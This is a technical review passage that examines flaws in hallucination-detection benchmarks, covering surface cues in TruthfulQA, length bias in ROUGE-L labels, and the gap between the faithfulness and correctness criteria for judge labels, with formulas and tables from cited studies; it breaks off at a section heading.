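Turner checked by hand how well the tricks score on 256 MC1 questions, where random guessing gets 22.4%. Always picking the odd one out gets 73%. Applying both tricks and guessing among whichever set of options is smaller gets 79.6%, though he later learned of a logical error in his marking and warns that this figure may be slightly high. Gemini 1.5 Pro got 66.6% when it applied the tricks without seeing the questions. GPT-4, which saw the questions, scored 60% at its release.

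These results seriously undermine multiple-choice scores obtained by showing a model all the options, but they don't carry over directly to probes. Both tricks need the whole list, and a probe gets one answer at a time, so it can only use cues within that answer. The lake item also contains such a cue, the word "nothing".

### The binary version

*New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025) was a quick response. It gives each question only two options, one true and one false, so neither trick works. The false answer, chosen by hand, expresses the misconception in question and, where possible, matches the true answer in format and length.

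Evans and colleagues also argue that past scores are probably sound. Nearly all the models they tested did better on the binary version than on the old one, whereas extra options should have helped a model that exploited them. But two options are also easier to guess from. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share $k$ of the questions, solves a share $h$ of the others with a trick and guesses the rest. It scores

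$$k + \frac{1-k}{2} \quad \text{on the binary version and} \quad k + (1-k)\big(h + 0.224\,(1-h)\big) \quad \text{on the old one.}$$

The binary score is higher whenever $h$ is below about 0.36, so a model could have used tricks on a third of the questions it didn't know without this comparison showing it.

### Cues that survived the revision

The new version still has cues inside the answers. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, gave a logistic regression just six numbers about each answer:

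- whether it opens with a negation
- how many negations it contains
- how much it hedges
- its word count
- its average word length
- how often it repeats words

The classifier was trained and tested on the 790 question pairs in the file, with both answers to each question kept on the same side of the split. Without access to the questions, it labeled 68.9% of answers correctly, with an AUROC of 0.715.

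Most of this comes from negation. According to the audit's project page, 25% of true answers open with a negation but only 6% of false ones do. Counts of single words show the same imbalance:

| Word | True answers containing it | False answers containing it |
|---|---|---|
| no | 195 | 49 |
| not | 96 | 38 |
| nothing | 61 | 0 |
| never | 7 | 6 |

A rule that calls every answer with the word "nothing" true is right 61 times out of 61, and it solves the lake item.

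Removing the two negation features lowers the AUROC to 0.592, while removing the hedging feature barely changes it, to 0.707. True answers are longer and more hedged than false ones, but flat denial matters far more than either difference. Still, people often describe TruthfulQA's true answers as hedged and its false ones as confident. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026), for example, attributes a logistic regression's 0.731 on TruthfulQA to true answers being longer and hedged. Specificity, which none of the six features measures, may be another cue, since a myth tends to name a definite outcome (seven years of bad luck, for instance) where the truth is that nothing much happens.

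The problem is much worse in HaluEval, where the six features reach an AUROC of 0.973 on the question-answering pairs. False answers in those pairs average 11.2 words, and correct ones average 2.3. Namjoo and colleagues also report that HaluBench copied 10,000 of its 14,900 examples from those pairs, including the labels. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's score of 0.91 on HaluBench therefore comes mostly from HaluEval's supplied answers.

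A stronger classifier scores higher on TruthfulQA. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on half of the binary version with the questions removed. It picked the true answer in 83% of the remaining pairs. Some of that accuracy could come from knowledge, because TruthfulQA's answers are mostly full sentences, and a model can judge a claim such as "Walt Disney is frozen" without seeing the question. The six-number classifier has no such knowledge, so its 68.9% is better evidence of a flaw in the dataset.

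The cues are partly a natural result of asking about myths, since the right answer is often "no". But a detector that has learned to classify denials as true will misclassify false denials.

### Whether probes use the cues

Aiersilan's linear probes scored at least 0.904 on supplied TruthfulQA answers, well above the 0.715 achieved with six numbers describing their wording. The gap could reflect a signal beyond wording, but a hidden state holds far more information about wording than those six numbers do, so 0.715 is only a lower bound on what wording alone can achieve.

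Namjoo and colleagues tested the dependence by having a language model write new questions about misconceptions with the cues reversed. The false answer was longer, hedged and opened with a negation, while the true answer was a short, plain assertion. After checks by a second model and by people, 131 pairs remained. They trained logistic regressions on the hidden states of several models using the binary TruthfulQA, and counted how often each regression scored the true answer higher in the new pairs, where chance is 50%.

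| Model supplying the hidden states | Trained on all 790 pairs | Trained on 476 cleaned pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26.7% | 45.0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 42.7% | 63.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 43.5% | 58.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.8% | 63.4% |

The Llama probe preferred the false answer almost three-quarters of the time, which is hard to explain unless it had learned the cues. Namjoo and colleagues made the "cleaned" subset by repeatedly removing the pairs that most reinforced the cues, until the six features separated true from false answers with an AUROC of only 0.528. Training on this subset helped most of the models, and training on a random subset of the same size did not produce the same gains.

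These figures may not fully apply to the usual probe, because the models are small and the probes used an average over the last layer instead of one token from a middle layer. The Qwen2.5-3B probe also gave mixed results, beating chance with both training sets in the table but averaging only 44.4% when trained on random sets of 476 pairs. Cleaning also removes most of the questions on superstitions (6 of 22 remain) and on myths and fairy tales (6 of 21 remain), which are close to what TruthfulQA mainly tests.

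Negation also makes experiments that change a model's behavior harder to interpret. Li, Patel and colleagues shifted the activations of selected heads in the "truthful" direction while the model generated its answers. For Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, the combined score for truthfulness and informativeness rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. A direction that only made the model deny things more often would also raise this score, because "no" is so often right on TruthfulQA. The same problem affects the intervention by Lee and colleagues on Qwen, which they also measured on TruthfulQA. The gains of 1.5 to 4.7 points that Li, Patel and colleagues found on three other datasets are evidence for a truth direction, because denial shouldn't help much there.

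### Repeating a myth and making something up

Lin and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a model gives false answers. One is that it lacks the answer and produces something plausible, which is a kind of fabrication. GPT-3 answered 14812 when asked for 1241 × 123 because it had not learned multiplication well enough. The other is that it has learned a misconception from its training text, as when GPT-3 answered that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. Further training on human text should reduce the first kind of error and may increase the second.

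The difference matters for detectors based on uncertainty, which miss mistakes that a model repeats in every sample. An invented date will often change between samples, but the model may repeat a myth it has absorbed each time. If its correct answers to other questions vary more than the myth does, an uncertainty score ranks the myth as more reliable than those answers.

AUROC shows exactly when this reverses the result. It is an average over hallucinated answers, so if a share $m$ of the errors are misconceptions,

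$$\text{AUROC} = m\,A_{\text{myth}} + (1-m)\,A_{\text{fab}},$$

where $A_{\text{myth}}$ and $A_{\text{fab}}$ are the scores for separating each kind of error from the correct answers. Take $A_{\text{fab}} = 0.85$ and $A_{\text{myth}} = 0.30$. On a dataset where 20% of the errors are misconceptions, the detector scores 0.74 and looks respectable. Where 80% are, it scores 0.41 and looks broken, although nothing about the detector has changed.

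Reversal does happen on supplied answers. Models' below-chance multiple-choice scores in 2021 mean that they tended to assign more probability to the myths than to the truth. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* reports a similar reversal for two methods that don't measure uncertainty. On TruthfulQA's answer pairs, an entailment model got 0.311 and a cosine-similarity score got 0.365, both favoring the false answers.

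When models write their own answers, the evidence suggests that uncertainty is a weaker signal of error but not a reversed one, which would give an AUROC below 0.5. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups. It averaged 0.115 for wrong TruthfulQA answers and 0.060 for right ones, but the AUROC was only 0.58. Across six models, *Uncertainty-Aware Fusion* (2025) reported AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.82 for semantic entropy and 0.51 to 0.80 for perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns lower probability to its own words.

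One possible reason is that a model's training data usually includes both the myth and its correction. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) describes TruthfulQA as a conflict between what people commonly say and what is correct, and such a conflict should leave the model with some uncertainty. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found the same pattern outside TruthfulQA. Agreement among five samples separated correct answers from errors with an AUROC of about 0.84 when the errors didn't draw on recalled knowledge about the subject, and about 0.62 when they did.

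So a good result on TruthfulQA is weak evidence that a detector can catch fabrication. A probe might succeed there by detecting that the model has stored both a myth and its correction, but when a model invents a court case, there is no correction to detect. A poor result for an uncertainty method is equally weak evidence that the method would miss an invented court case. A few TruthfulQA questions, however, have no answer the model could know, and their reference answer is "I have no comment." Models also make confident errors on questions that don't involve myths. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) gives examples from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, where a model had the necessary knowledge but still gave a wrong answer with high probability and low semantic entropy.

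### Small, old and public

TruthfulQA's 5,918 pairs come from only 817 questions, so the dataset is smaller than it looks. Holding out a fifth of the questions leaves about 163 for testing, and an accuracy of 80% on one answer per question then has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way.

Some of TruthfulQA's reference answers have become dated. Turner found 19 questions out of 256 whose answer depends on an unstated date, and judged that about 15 of those answers could plausibly change. One of the questions asks when the most recent pandemic occurred. *HalluLens* (2025), a hallucination benchmark, also warns of wrong or outdated reference answers. Some answers were disputed from the start, with an outside checker choosing a different answer from Lin and colleagues on 7 of 100 sampled questions. Lin and colleagues attributed some of these disagreements to the checker's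 mistakes, and reworded 43 questions to make them less ambiguous.

Lin and colleagues chose many of the questions because GPT-3 failed them, but by January 2025 Evans and colleagues judged that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human performance on the binary version. High accuracy makes it harder to test a detector, because there are fewer errors to detect. A model that gets 95% of the questions right makes about 41 errors in the whole dataset.

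Modern models have very likely trained on TruthfulQA too. Its questions and labeled answers have been on GitHub since 2021, and Evans and colleagues acknowledge that developers may use the benchmark, or questions inspired by it, as a target when refining their models. Namjoo and colleagues concede that they can't fully separate such contamination from ability, even in their cleaned subset. Neither group tested whether a particular model had trained on the answers. If a model has memorized the lists of true and false answers, a probe could detect which list an answer came from and appear to detect truth.

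### Why keep it

TruthfulQA is still worth using because it tests misconceptions, the errors that sampling and probability scores are worst at catching. Many readers already believe these misconceptions, which makes them both common and dangerous. If hidden states can reveal that a model is repeating a myth that its training data also refutes, a probe can catch errors that asking the model ten times would miss. A benchmark of only obscure trivia would not show this advantage.

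The generated-answer test suits this purpose better because it uses the model's own errors, but it still needs a text-only control. A model that answers "No" to a question about a myth is usually right, so negation predicts the label there too, as does "I have no comment". A probe that beat both that control and semantic entropy on the same generated answers would be detecting something beyond the answer's wording and the model's uncertainty.

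## Labels from word overlap, and the part played by answer length

Common question sets for testing generated answers have thousands of questions, so most researchers label the answers with a program that compares them with reference answers. For years the usual program counted shared words. This method labels many correct answers as hallucinations, mainly long ones, so a detector whose score rises with answer length can appear to work without detecting falsehood.

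### ROUGE-L

ROUGE-L is a measure from 2004 for scoring summaries. It takes the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. If that sequence has $L$ words, the answer $n$ words and the reference $m$ words, then precision is $L/n$, recall is $L/m$, and the usual score combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \frac{L}{n} \cdot \frac{L}{m}}{\frac{L}{n} + \frac{L}{m}} = \frac{2L}{n+m}.$$

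An answer counts as correct if its score clears a threshold, usually 0.3 or 0.5.

Suppose the reference is "Canberra" and the model answers "The capital of Australia is Canberra". One word matches, so the score is $2/(6+1) = 0.286$, and even the lenient threshold makes this a hallucination. Whenever an $n$-word answer contains a one-word reference, the score is $2/(n+1)$:

| Words in the correct answer | ROUGE-L | Label at 0.3 | Label at 0.5 |
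|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | correct | correct |
| 2 | 0.67 | correct | correct |
| 4 | 0.40 | correct | hallucinated |
| 5 | 0.33 | correct | hallucinated |
| 6 | 0.29 | hallucinated | hallucinated |
| 12 | 0.15 | hallucinated | hallucinated |

Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, give an example of the last row. Asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, a model replied that Jane Austen wrote it and it came out in 1813, while the reference was just "1813". They found that penalizing correct but wordy answers like this one was the most frequent type of ROUGE-L error. A longer reference raises the score, but the length needed grows in proportion to the answer's length. For a 100-word answer to score 0.3, the reference would need at least 18 words, even if all of them appeared in the answer.

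ROUGE-L can also label wrong answers as correct. "23 episodes" scores 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes". The effect is worse when the reference is a full sentence, as on TruthfulQA. "The capital of Australia is Sydney" scores 0.83 against "The capital of Australia is Canberra", so it counts as correct under both thresholds.

There is no agreed threshold. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, list the rules behind several well-known detectors. One paper uses ROUGE-L above 0.3, others use ROUGE-L above 0.5, and an alternative rule uses sentence-embedding similarity above 0.5 or 0.9. A better threshold isn't enough to fix the problem. The researchers tried every ROUGE-L threshold from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 against 900 human labels, and report that agreement with people was substantially lower for all their automated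 label sources than agreement between two people.

### BLEURT

TruthfulQA's answers vary too much in wording for labels based on word overlap to be convincing, so papers that use the benchmark often score answers with BLEURT, a small language model trained to rate how similar two texts are. In their HaloScope experiments, Du and colleagues labeled an answer truthful if its BLEURT similarity to the reference was above 0.5. *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection* (2025) and *Bolster Hallucination Detection via Prompt-Guided Data Augmentation* (2025) kept this rule and used GPT-4o labels as a supplementary check.

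Papers have since begun to label answers with language models instead of word overlap. *Shaking to Reveal* (2025) still uses a cut-off of 0.5, but has the large language model DeepSeek-V3 rate the similarity. *Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories for Hallucination Detection via Answer-agreement Representation Shaping* (2026) takes its main labels from a judge model and uses ROUGE-L (with a cut-off of 0.3) and BLEURT only as checks.

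BLEURT still measures similarity rather than truth. A myth and its correction often share a subject and most of their words, so a threshold of 0.5 may not separate their scores. BLEURT's mistakes are also harder to predict than ROUGE-L's because it has no simple formula.

### What wrong labels do to AUROC

Labeling errors that are unrelated to a detector's score only make the detector look worse. If the errors are related to the score, they can also make it look better.

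Let $a$ be the share of true hallucinations among the items labeled hallucinated, and $b$ the share of true hallucinations among the items labeled correct. Perfect labels have $a = 1$ and $b = 0$. Let $A$ be the detector's true AUROC. Assume that, once we know whether an answer is really false, its label tells us nothing more about its score. Now draw one item labeled hallucinated and one labeled correct. There are four possibilities:

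| Truth about the first item | Truth about the second | Share of pairs | Chance that the first scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| hallucinated | correct | $a(1-b)$ | $A$ |
| hallucinated | hallucinated | $ab$ | $\tfrac12$ |
| correct | correct | $(1-a)(1-b)$ | $\tfrac12$ |
| correct | hallucinated | $(1-a)b$ | $1-A$ |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding up gives the measured AUROC. Since the shares sum to 1, it simplifies to

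$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} - \tfrac12 = (a-b)\,\big(A - \tfrac12\big).$$

With $a = 0.7$ and $b = 0.1$, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 has a measured AUROC of 0.68. As long as $a$ is larger than $b$, errors of this kind move every detector's AUROC closer to 0.5 by the same factor. They can hide real improvements but not create false ones, and with enough data they don't change the detectors' ranking.

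To inflate a score, the errors have to go along with it. Take a detector that only counts words, and a model whose right and wrong answers are equally long: 100 correct answers and 100 false ones, half of each group two words long and the other half eight. The detector knows nothing about truth, and its true AUROC is 0.5. Now label the answers with ROUGE-L at 0.3 and one-word references. The 50 short correct answers pass. The 50 long correct ones fail, along with all the false ones, so the "hallucinated" pile has 100 long answers and 50 short ones. A random item from that pile is longer than a random "correct" item two times out of three and ties otherwise, which makes the measured AUROC

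$$\tfrac23 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac13 \approx 0.83 .$$

A detector that favored long answers would get 0.17 from the same data.

The formula also gives a way to catch errors that aren't independent. If two label sources both made independent errors, switching between them would stretch or shrink every detector's distance from 0.5 by one common factor. Du and colleagues labeled the answers of LLaMA-2-7b-chat to TruthfulQA twice, once with BLEURT and once with ROUGE-L, both at 0.5:

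| Detector | AUROC, BLEURT labels | AUROC, ROUGE-L labels |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.568 | 0.426 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.622 | 0.470 |
| EigenScore | 0.519 | 0.673 |
| HaloScope | 0.786 | 0.742 |

The detectors' results do not change by a common factor when the labels change. EigenScore moves away from 0.5 while semantic entropy crosses to the other side of it, and the two swap places. The test set has only about 200 questions, so some of the movement is noise, but noise is unlikely to explain 15-point shifts in opposite directions. At least one of the label sources must contain errors that depend on what these detectors measure. Du and colleagues call their results robust to the change of labels, which is fair for HaloScope itself but not for its comparison with EigenScore, where HaloScope's lead falls from 27 points to 7.

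### Length on both sides

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, prove the shrinking result in slightly different notation, then look for the dependence that makes it fail. They ran eight detection methods on four datasets (TriviaQA, SQuAD, NQ-Open and SimpleQA) with four models (Falcon-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and two versions of Mistral-7B). They varied only the label source, comparing seven. Their prompt asked for "a single brief but complete sentence", a format that lowers ROUGE-L scores when the reference is short.

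Several detectors depend on answer length by construction. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each below 1, so every extra token makes the answer look less certain. Semantic entropy uses the same product unless the researcher normalizes it. Santilli and colleagues found that several of the methods correlated significantly with length, some positively and some negatively. They also found that ROUGE-L's F1 score, which is used to label answers, strongly favors short ones.

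Two baselines that measure only the answer's length, in tokens or in characters, were competitive with the real detectors when the labels came from word overlap or embedding similarity, but ranked last when the labels came from judge models. Sequence probability, perplexity and trained probes also changed rank considerably.

To decide which labels to trust, Santilli and colleagues had four annotators mark each of 450 Qwen answers, 150 from each of three datasets. Labels from judge models matched the annotators' labels most closely. The annotators saw the reference answer and had to ignore their own knowledge, so they judged whether the two answers were equivalent, not whether Qwen's answer was true. That is a reasonable standard for ROUGE-L, which is also meant to measure how well an answer matches the reference.

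The best word-overlap rule was ROUGE-L recall with a threshold of 1, which requires every word of the reference to appear in the answer in the right order. The recall formula does not include $n$, so wordy answers are not penalized. But an answer that lists several guesses, such as "Sydney, Melbourne or Canberra", also gets full marks. For the F1 version, the best threshold varied with the task and the wordiness of the answers, and some thresholds from earlier papers gave labels that had no agreement with human judgments.

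Length is the easiest shared influence to find, but there may be others. Santilli and colleagues suggest that rare words could also both raise the model's uncertainty and lower the answer's overlap with the reference.

### The 45.9% drop

Janiak and colleagues make the best-known case against ROUGE-L. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to answer 3,610 questions from NQ-Open, 3,842 from TriviaQA and 4,150 from SQuAD. For each question, they generated one answer to label, at a low temperature, and ten more at a higher temperature for the detectors that need samples. They labeled each low-temperature answer with ROUGE-L at a threshold of 0.3 and again with GPT-4o-mini as a judge, counting refusals as hallucinations.

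Three annotators also marked 200 of Mistral's NQ-Open answers. Measured against them, the judge and ROUGE-L both caught 95.7% of the hallucinations, but 73.6% of the judge's flags were right and only 40.1% of ROUGE-L's. (One passage of the paper describes ROUGE-L as precise but prone to missing hallucinations, which is the reverse of the numbers.)

We can't infer much about ROUGE-L in general from the 40.1%, because the sample wasn't random. According to the appendix to *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak and colleagues deliberately picked answers on which ROUGE-L and the judge disagreed. The sample must include some agreements, since two labelers that always disagree can't both catch 95.7% of the hallucinations, but disagreements are clearly overrepresented. On the full datasets, with the judge's labels as the standard, 63% of ROUGE-L's flags were right for Mistral and 73% for Llama, which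 is still poor. The human study shows that the judge is usually right when the two conflict, but it doesn't establish how reliable judges are in general.

The table gives the AUROCs on NQ-Open for prompts without example answers. LN-entropy is an uncertainty score corrected for length, and eRank and LogDet measure how widely an answer's hidden states spread out.

| Detector | Llama, ROUGE-L | Llama, judge | Mistral, ROUGE-L | Mistral, judge |
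|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.709 | 0.700 | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| LN-entropy | 0.521 | 0.605 | 0.718 | 0.645 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.778 | 0.742 | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| EigenScore | 0.816 | 0.686 | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| eRank | 0.825 | 0.632 | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| LogDet | 0.511 | 0.515 | 0.628 | 0.508 |
| Answer length | 0.834 | 0.616 | 0.934 | 0.634 |

Under ROUGE-L, answer length outperforms every detector for both models. Janiak and colleagues adapted eRank as a new way to detect hallucinations, but they report its ROUGE-L score of 0.925 as an example of how ROUGE-L can mislead people who develop detectors, rather than as a success.

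The paper's headline figure, a drop in scores of up to 45.9%, is for Mistral's perplexity. The score fell by 0.268, from 0.852 to 0.584, and dividing that fall by the lower number gives 45.9%. Dividing by the starting value, as is normal for a drop, gives 31%. The paper uses both methods, so Llama's average fall for eRank appears as 20.2% in one table and as 16.7% in another, where the calculation uses the starting value. Percentages calculated either way mean little on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Measured from 0.5, Mistral's perplexity lost about three quarters of its apparent advantage over guessing.

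With Llama, the score for LN-entropy rose under the judge on all three datasets, and on TriviaQA the score for perplexity rose from 0.733 to 0.789 and the score for semantic entropy from 0.769 to 0.832. These results contradict the paper's claim of "steep performance drops across all methods". The shrinking formula predicts rises when better labels replace labels with independent errors, so the falls in other scores need another explanation.

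How badly independence fails can be estimated for Mistral on NQ-Open. ROUGE-L marked 92.2% of the answers wrong and the judge marked 61.0% wrong. If we take the judge's labels as the truth, at most $61.0/92.2 = 66\%$ of ROUGE-L's "hallucinations" were real, so $a - b$ can't be above 0.66. With independent errors, answer length, at 0.634 under the judge, would then have measured at most

$$0.5 + 0.66 \times 0.134 \approx 0.59$$

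under ROUGE-L. It measured 0.934.

Much of this depends on how the model phrases its answers. The prompt said to answer "as briefly as possible", but Mistral often didn't. When Janiak and colleagues added five examples with short answers, the share of Mistral's NQ-Open answers labeled correct under ROUGE-L rose from 7.8% to 20.9%, although the judge labeled slightly fewer correct. EigenScore's average drop for Mistral shrank from 0.161 to 0.066. For Llama, the average drops nearly vanished, and semantic entropy did better with the judge's labels than with ROUGE-L's.

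### A possible problem with the signs

The AUROCs in *The Illusion of Progress* may not show whether a detector's high scores indicate hallucinations or correct answers. Of the 216 values in the full results, twelve lie between 0.50 and 0.52 and none is below 0.5. Useless detectors should fall on both sides of 0.5. Janiak and colleagues probably scored each detector in whichever direction gave the higher AUROC.

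The eRank results support the same conclusion. Janiak and colleagues expected a low eRank to signal hallucination, but eRank rises with answer length (the correlation is 0.80 for Mistral), and ROUGE-L marks long answers as hallucinated. The 0.925 score must therefore come almost entirely from treating a *high* eRank as a sign of hallucination.

If this is right, the headline example has to be read differently. Mistral's perplexity correlates negatively with answer length (−0.42), presumably because a sentence that repeats the question is easy to predict. ROUGE-L would then have marked the low-perplexity answers as hallucinated, and a normal perplexity detector, which flags high values, would have scored about 0.15 instead of 0.85. Better labels would have raised that score. The argument against ROUGE-L would still hold, and might even be stronger, but the example would show that its labels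 made perplexity look worse than it was, rather than better.

### What repeating an answer does

Janiak and colleagues also lengthened Mistral's answers by repeating sentences in them. Repetition adds no facts, so it can't make an answer more or less true. But on NQ-Open, the detector's AUROC with ROUGE-L labels rose from 0.852 to 0.935 after one repetition and to 0.964 after four. On SQuAD it rose from 0.842 to 0.948, and on TriviaQA from 0.843 to 0.919. They don't name the detector, but its starting values on NQ-Open and TriviaQA match those of perplexity.

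The formula for a one-word reference explains most of this. One repetition turns an $n$-word answer into $2n$ words, and its score becomes $2/(2n+1)$, since the reference can match only once. At a threshold of 0.3, answers of up to five words passed before the repetition, but only those of one or two words pass after it. After four repetitions, only one-word answers pass. The labels then indicate little more than whether an answer was very short, so any detector that tracks length can reproduce them almost perfectly.

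### Length as a real signal

Wrong answers still tended to be longer under the judge's labels, where the length of a single answer scored between 0.616 and 0.729. The average length of the ten samples scored slightly higher. With example answers in the prompt, its mean score for Mistral was 0.713, ahead of EigenScore (0.694), LN-entropy (0.659) and perplexity (0.635).

The claim that length rivals sophisticated detectors holds for some detectors but not others. Semantic entropy beat the length of the single answer in all twelve combinations of model, dataset and prompt. EigenScore beat length in ten, often narrowly. Its correlation with length is 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, so it is hard to say what EigenScore adds beyond length.

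Janiak and colleagues suggest that false answers run long because models elaborate to keep a wrong answer coherent and because one mistake leads to more, but they didn't test either explanation. They also cite the longer false answers in HaluEval as a sign that the link between length and falsehood is fundamental. Those answers can't be evidence for that, because ChatGPT wrote them under instructions that allowed extra words.

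Long answers are also more likely to contain a hallucination simply because they make more claims. If an answer makes $k$ claims, each independently wrong with probability $p$, and one wrong claim makes the whole answer a hallucination, the probability of a hallucination is $1-(1-p)^k$. With $p = 0.05$, this is 23% for five claims and 64% for twenty. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) reports a similar pattern on RAGTruth. For one model, the share of answers with a hallucination rose from 0.27 in the shortest fifth to 0.85 in the longest. Length is therefore a legitimate signal for a detector, but it can't help a user tell which of two equally long answers is false.

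### Trained probes

Janiak and colleagues tested only unsupervised detectors. They left out trained probes, citing the cost of labels and poor performance on new domains. Their results therefore may not apply to trained probes, which most of the activation literature is about.

Trained probes could do either worse or better under bad labels. EigenScore's formula is fixed, and its link with length is a side effect. But a probe trained on ROUGE-L labels will probably learn to use length, and will score higher for doing so when tested on ROUGE-L labels. If the labels don't depend on length, training will teach the same probe to use length only to the extent that it is really connected with error.

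Santilli and colleagues provide some evidence that the choice of label source affects probes too. They trained logistic-regression probes on the final token of the answer, one version with a judge's labels and another with ROUGE-L recall. Probes were among the methods whose relative performance changed most with the label source.

Comparing scores across papers doesn't show how large the effect is. In *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection*, SAPLMA gets 0.817 on TruthfulQA with Qwen2.5-7B and BLEURT labels. In *Shaking to Reveal*, a linear probe gets 0.706 on the same dataset with the instruction-tuned version of that model and labels from DeepSeek-V3. But the second experiment allowed only 100 labeled examples for training, which could explain the gap by itself. A cleaner experiment would use the same answers throughout, train one probe on each label source, and test each probe on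 both sets of labels. If the probe trained on ROUGE-L labels does well on those labels and badly on human ones, it has learned patterns specific to ROUGE-L labeling.

### Comparing answers of the same length

A simpler check is to compute the AUROC separately for answers of similar length. Within each fifth of RAGTruth by length, length alone scored only 0.54 to 0.57, so a detector that does much better in every fifth must be using something else. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) ran this check on a detector that reads hidden states. The detector scored between 0.955 and 0.980 in every quarter of the data by length, so it isn't relying mainly on length. Its score fell to 0.865 in the longest tenth, but that group had only 31 items.

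*When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026) controls for answer length in its test set by sorting answers into length bins and matching hallucinated with correct answers from the same bin. After matching, length alone scored between 0.500 and 0.530 for every combination of four models and two datasets. The matched sets had between 746 and 2,208 items, which is enough for a useful comparison.

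Matching answers by length can't correct the labels, though. With a ROUGE-L threshold of 0.3 and one-word references, every answer of six or more words counts as a hallucination, so the bins for longer answers contain no answers labeled correct to match with. Matching would discard those bins, including all the long correct answers that ROUGE-L mislabeled, and leave only very short answers in the test.

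## Labels from entailment models and judge models

Entailment models and judge models compare meanings instead of words, so they should label long answers more accurately than word overlap does, but a judge model can still label a correct answer a hallucination. For example, one benchmark question is which city the River Yarra flows through, and the reference answer is "Melbourne". A small language model answered that it flows through Melbourne, the capital of the Australian state of Victoria. Word overlap would fail this answer for its length. When Valjakka and colleagues had GPT-5-mini judge the answer, GPT-5-mini also labeled it a hallucination. The prompt defined a hallucination as any claim that the reference doesn't support, and "Melbourne" alone doesn't support the claim about Victoria.

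### Unsupported and false

A "hallucination" label can mean that the reference doesn't support the answer, or that the answer is false. Valjakka and colleagues call the first criterion reference faithfulness and the second factual correctness. Let $a$ be the answer, $R$ the set of reference answers and $c$ a single claim in $a$. Write $R \models c$ if the reference is enough to establish $c$, and $R \models \neg c$ if it contradicts $c$. With 1 meaning "hallucinated", the two labels are

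$$y_{\text{faith}} = \mathbf{1}\big[\exists\, c \in \text{claims}(a):\ R \not\models c\,\big],$$

$$y_{\text{fact}} = \mathbf{1}\big[\exists\, c \in \text{claims}(a):\ R \models \neg c \ \text{ or }\ (c \text{ is specific and } c \text{ is false})\,\big].$$

A specific claim is one that somebody could look up, such as a name, date or place. Four kinds of answer show how the labels compare:

| Answer (reference: "Melbourne") | Kind | $y_{\text{faith}}$ | $y_{\text{fact}}$ |
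|---|---|---|---|
| Melbourne | correct core alone | 0 | 0 |
| Melbourne, the capital of Victoria | correct core, true addition | 1 | 0 |
| Melbourne, the capital of Queensland | correct core, false addition | 1 | 1 |
| Sydney | wrong core | 1 | 1 |

The labels differ only for the true addition. If the reference is true, it can't establish a false claim, so every answer that is hallucinated under $y_{\text{fact}}$ is also hallucinated under $y_{\text{faith}}$. Measured against factual correctness, a perfect faithfulness labeler therefore never misses a hallucination. Its only errors are false alarms on answers that add something true or too vague to check.

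Faithfulness is the right criterion when the model is supposed to stick to a source, as in summarization or on RAGTruth, but it is a poor proxy for truth when the "source" is a one-word answer to a trivia question.

### Entailment labels

To measure the effect, Valjakka and colleagues took 300 questions, about 100 each from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and TruthfulQA. Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B answered each one. One annotator marked all 900 answers for factual correctness, starting from the reference and searching the web when it wasn't enough. A second annotator independently marked 300 of them.

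The two people agreed on 271 of those 300, or 90.3%. Raw agreement flatters labelers when one label is common, so the researchers report Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the labelers agreed, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, given how often each labeler uses each label. A kappa of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The two people would have agreed about half the time by chance, and their kappa was 0.808.

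The entailment model, T5-11B, labeled an answer hallucinated if the probability that the reference entailed it was below 0.5. It agreed with the main annotator on 122 of Gemma's 300 answers (40.7%). It flagged 286 of those answers and the annotator flagged 114, so the agreement expected by chance was 39.1% and kappa was 0.025. The kappas for Mistral and Llama were 0.049 and 0.053. Over all 900 answers, the entailment model flagged 863 and the annotator flagged 401.

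The label errors on Gemma's answers would lower a detector's measured AUROC to about 0.55 from a true value of 0.80, even if the errors were unrelated to the detector. Lowering the threshold to 0.01, the best setting for each model's answers, raised kappa only to between 0.217 and 0.395.

Valjakka and colleagues attribute these results to the faithfulness criterion, but the set-up probably made them worse, because the entailment model received the reference answer as its premise without the question. "Melbourne" alone doesn't strictly entail even an answer such as "The River Yarra flows through Melbourne". An entailment model that also received the question might do considerably better, so these results don't show that entailment labels are unreliable in general.

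### What the judge's prompt defines

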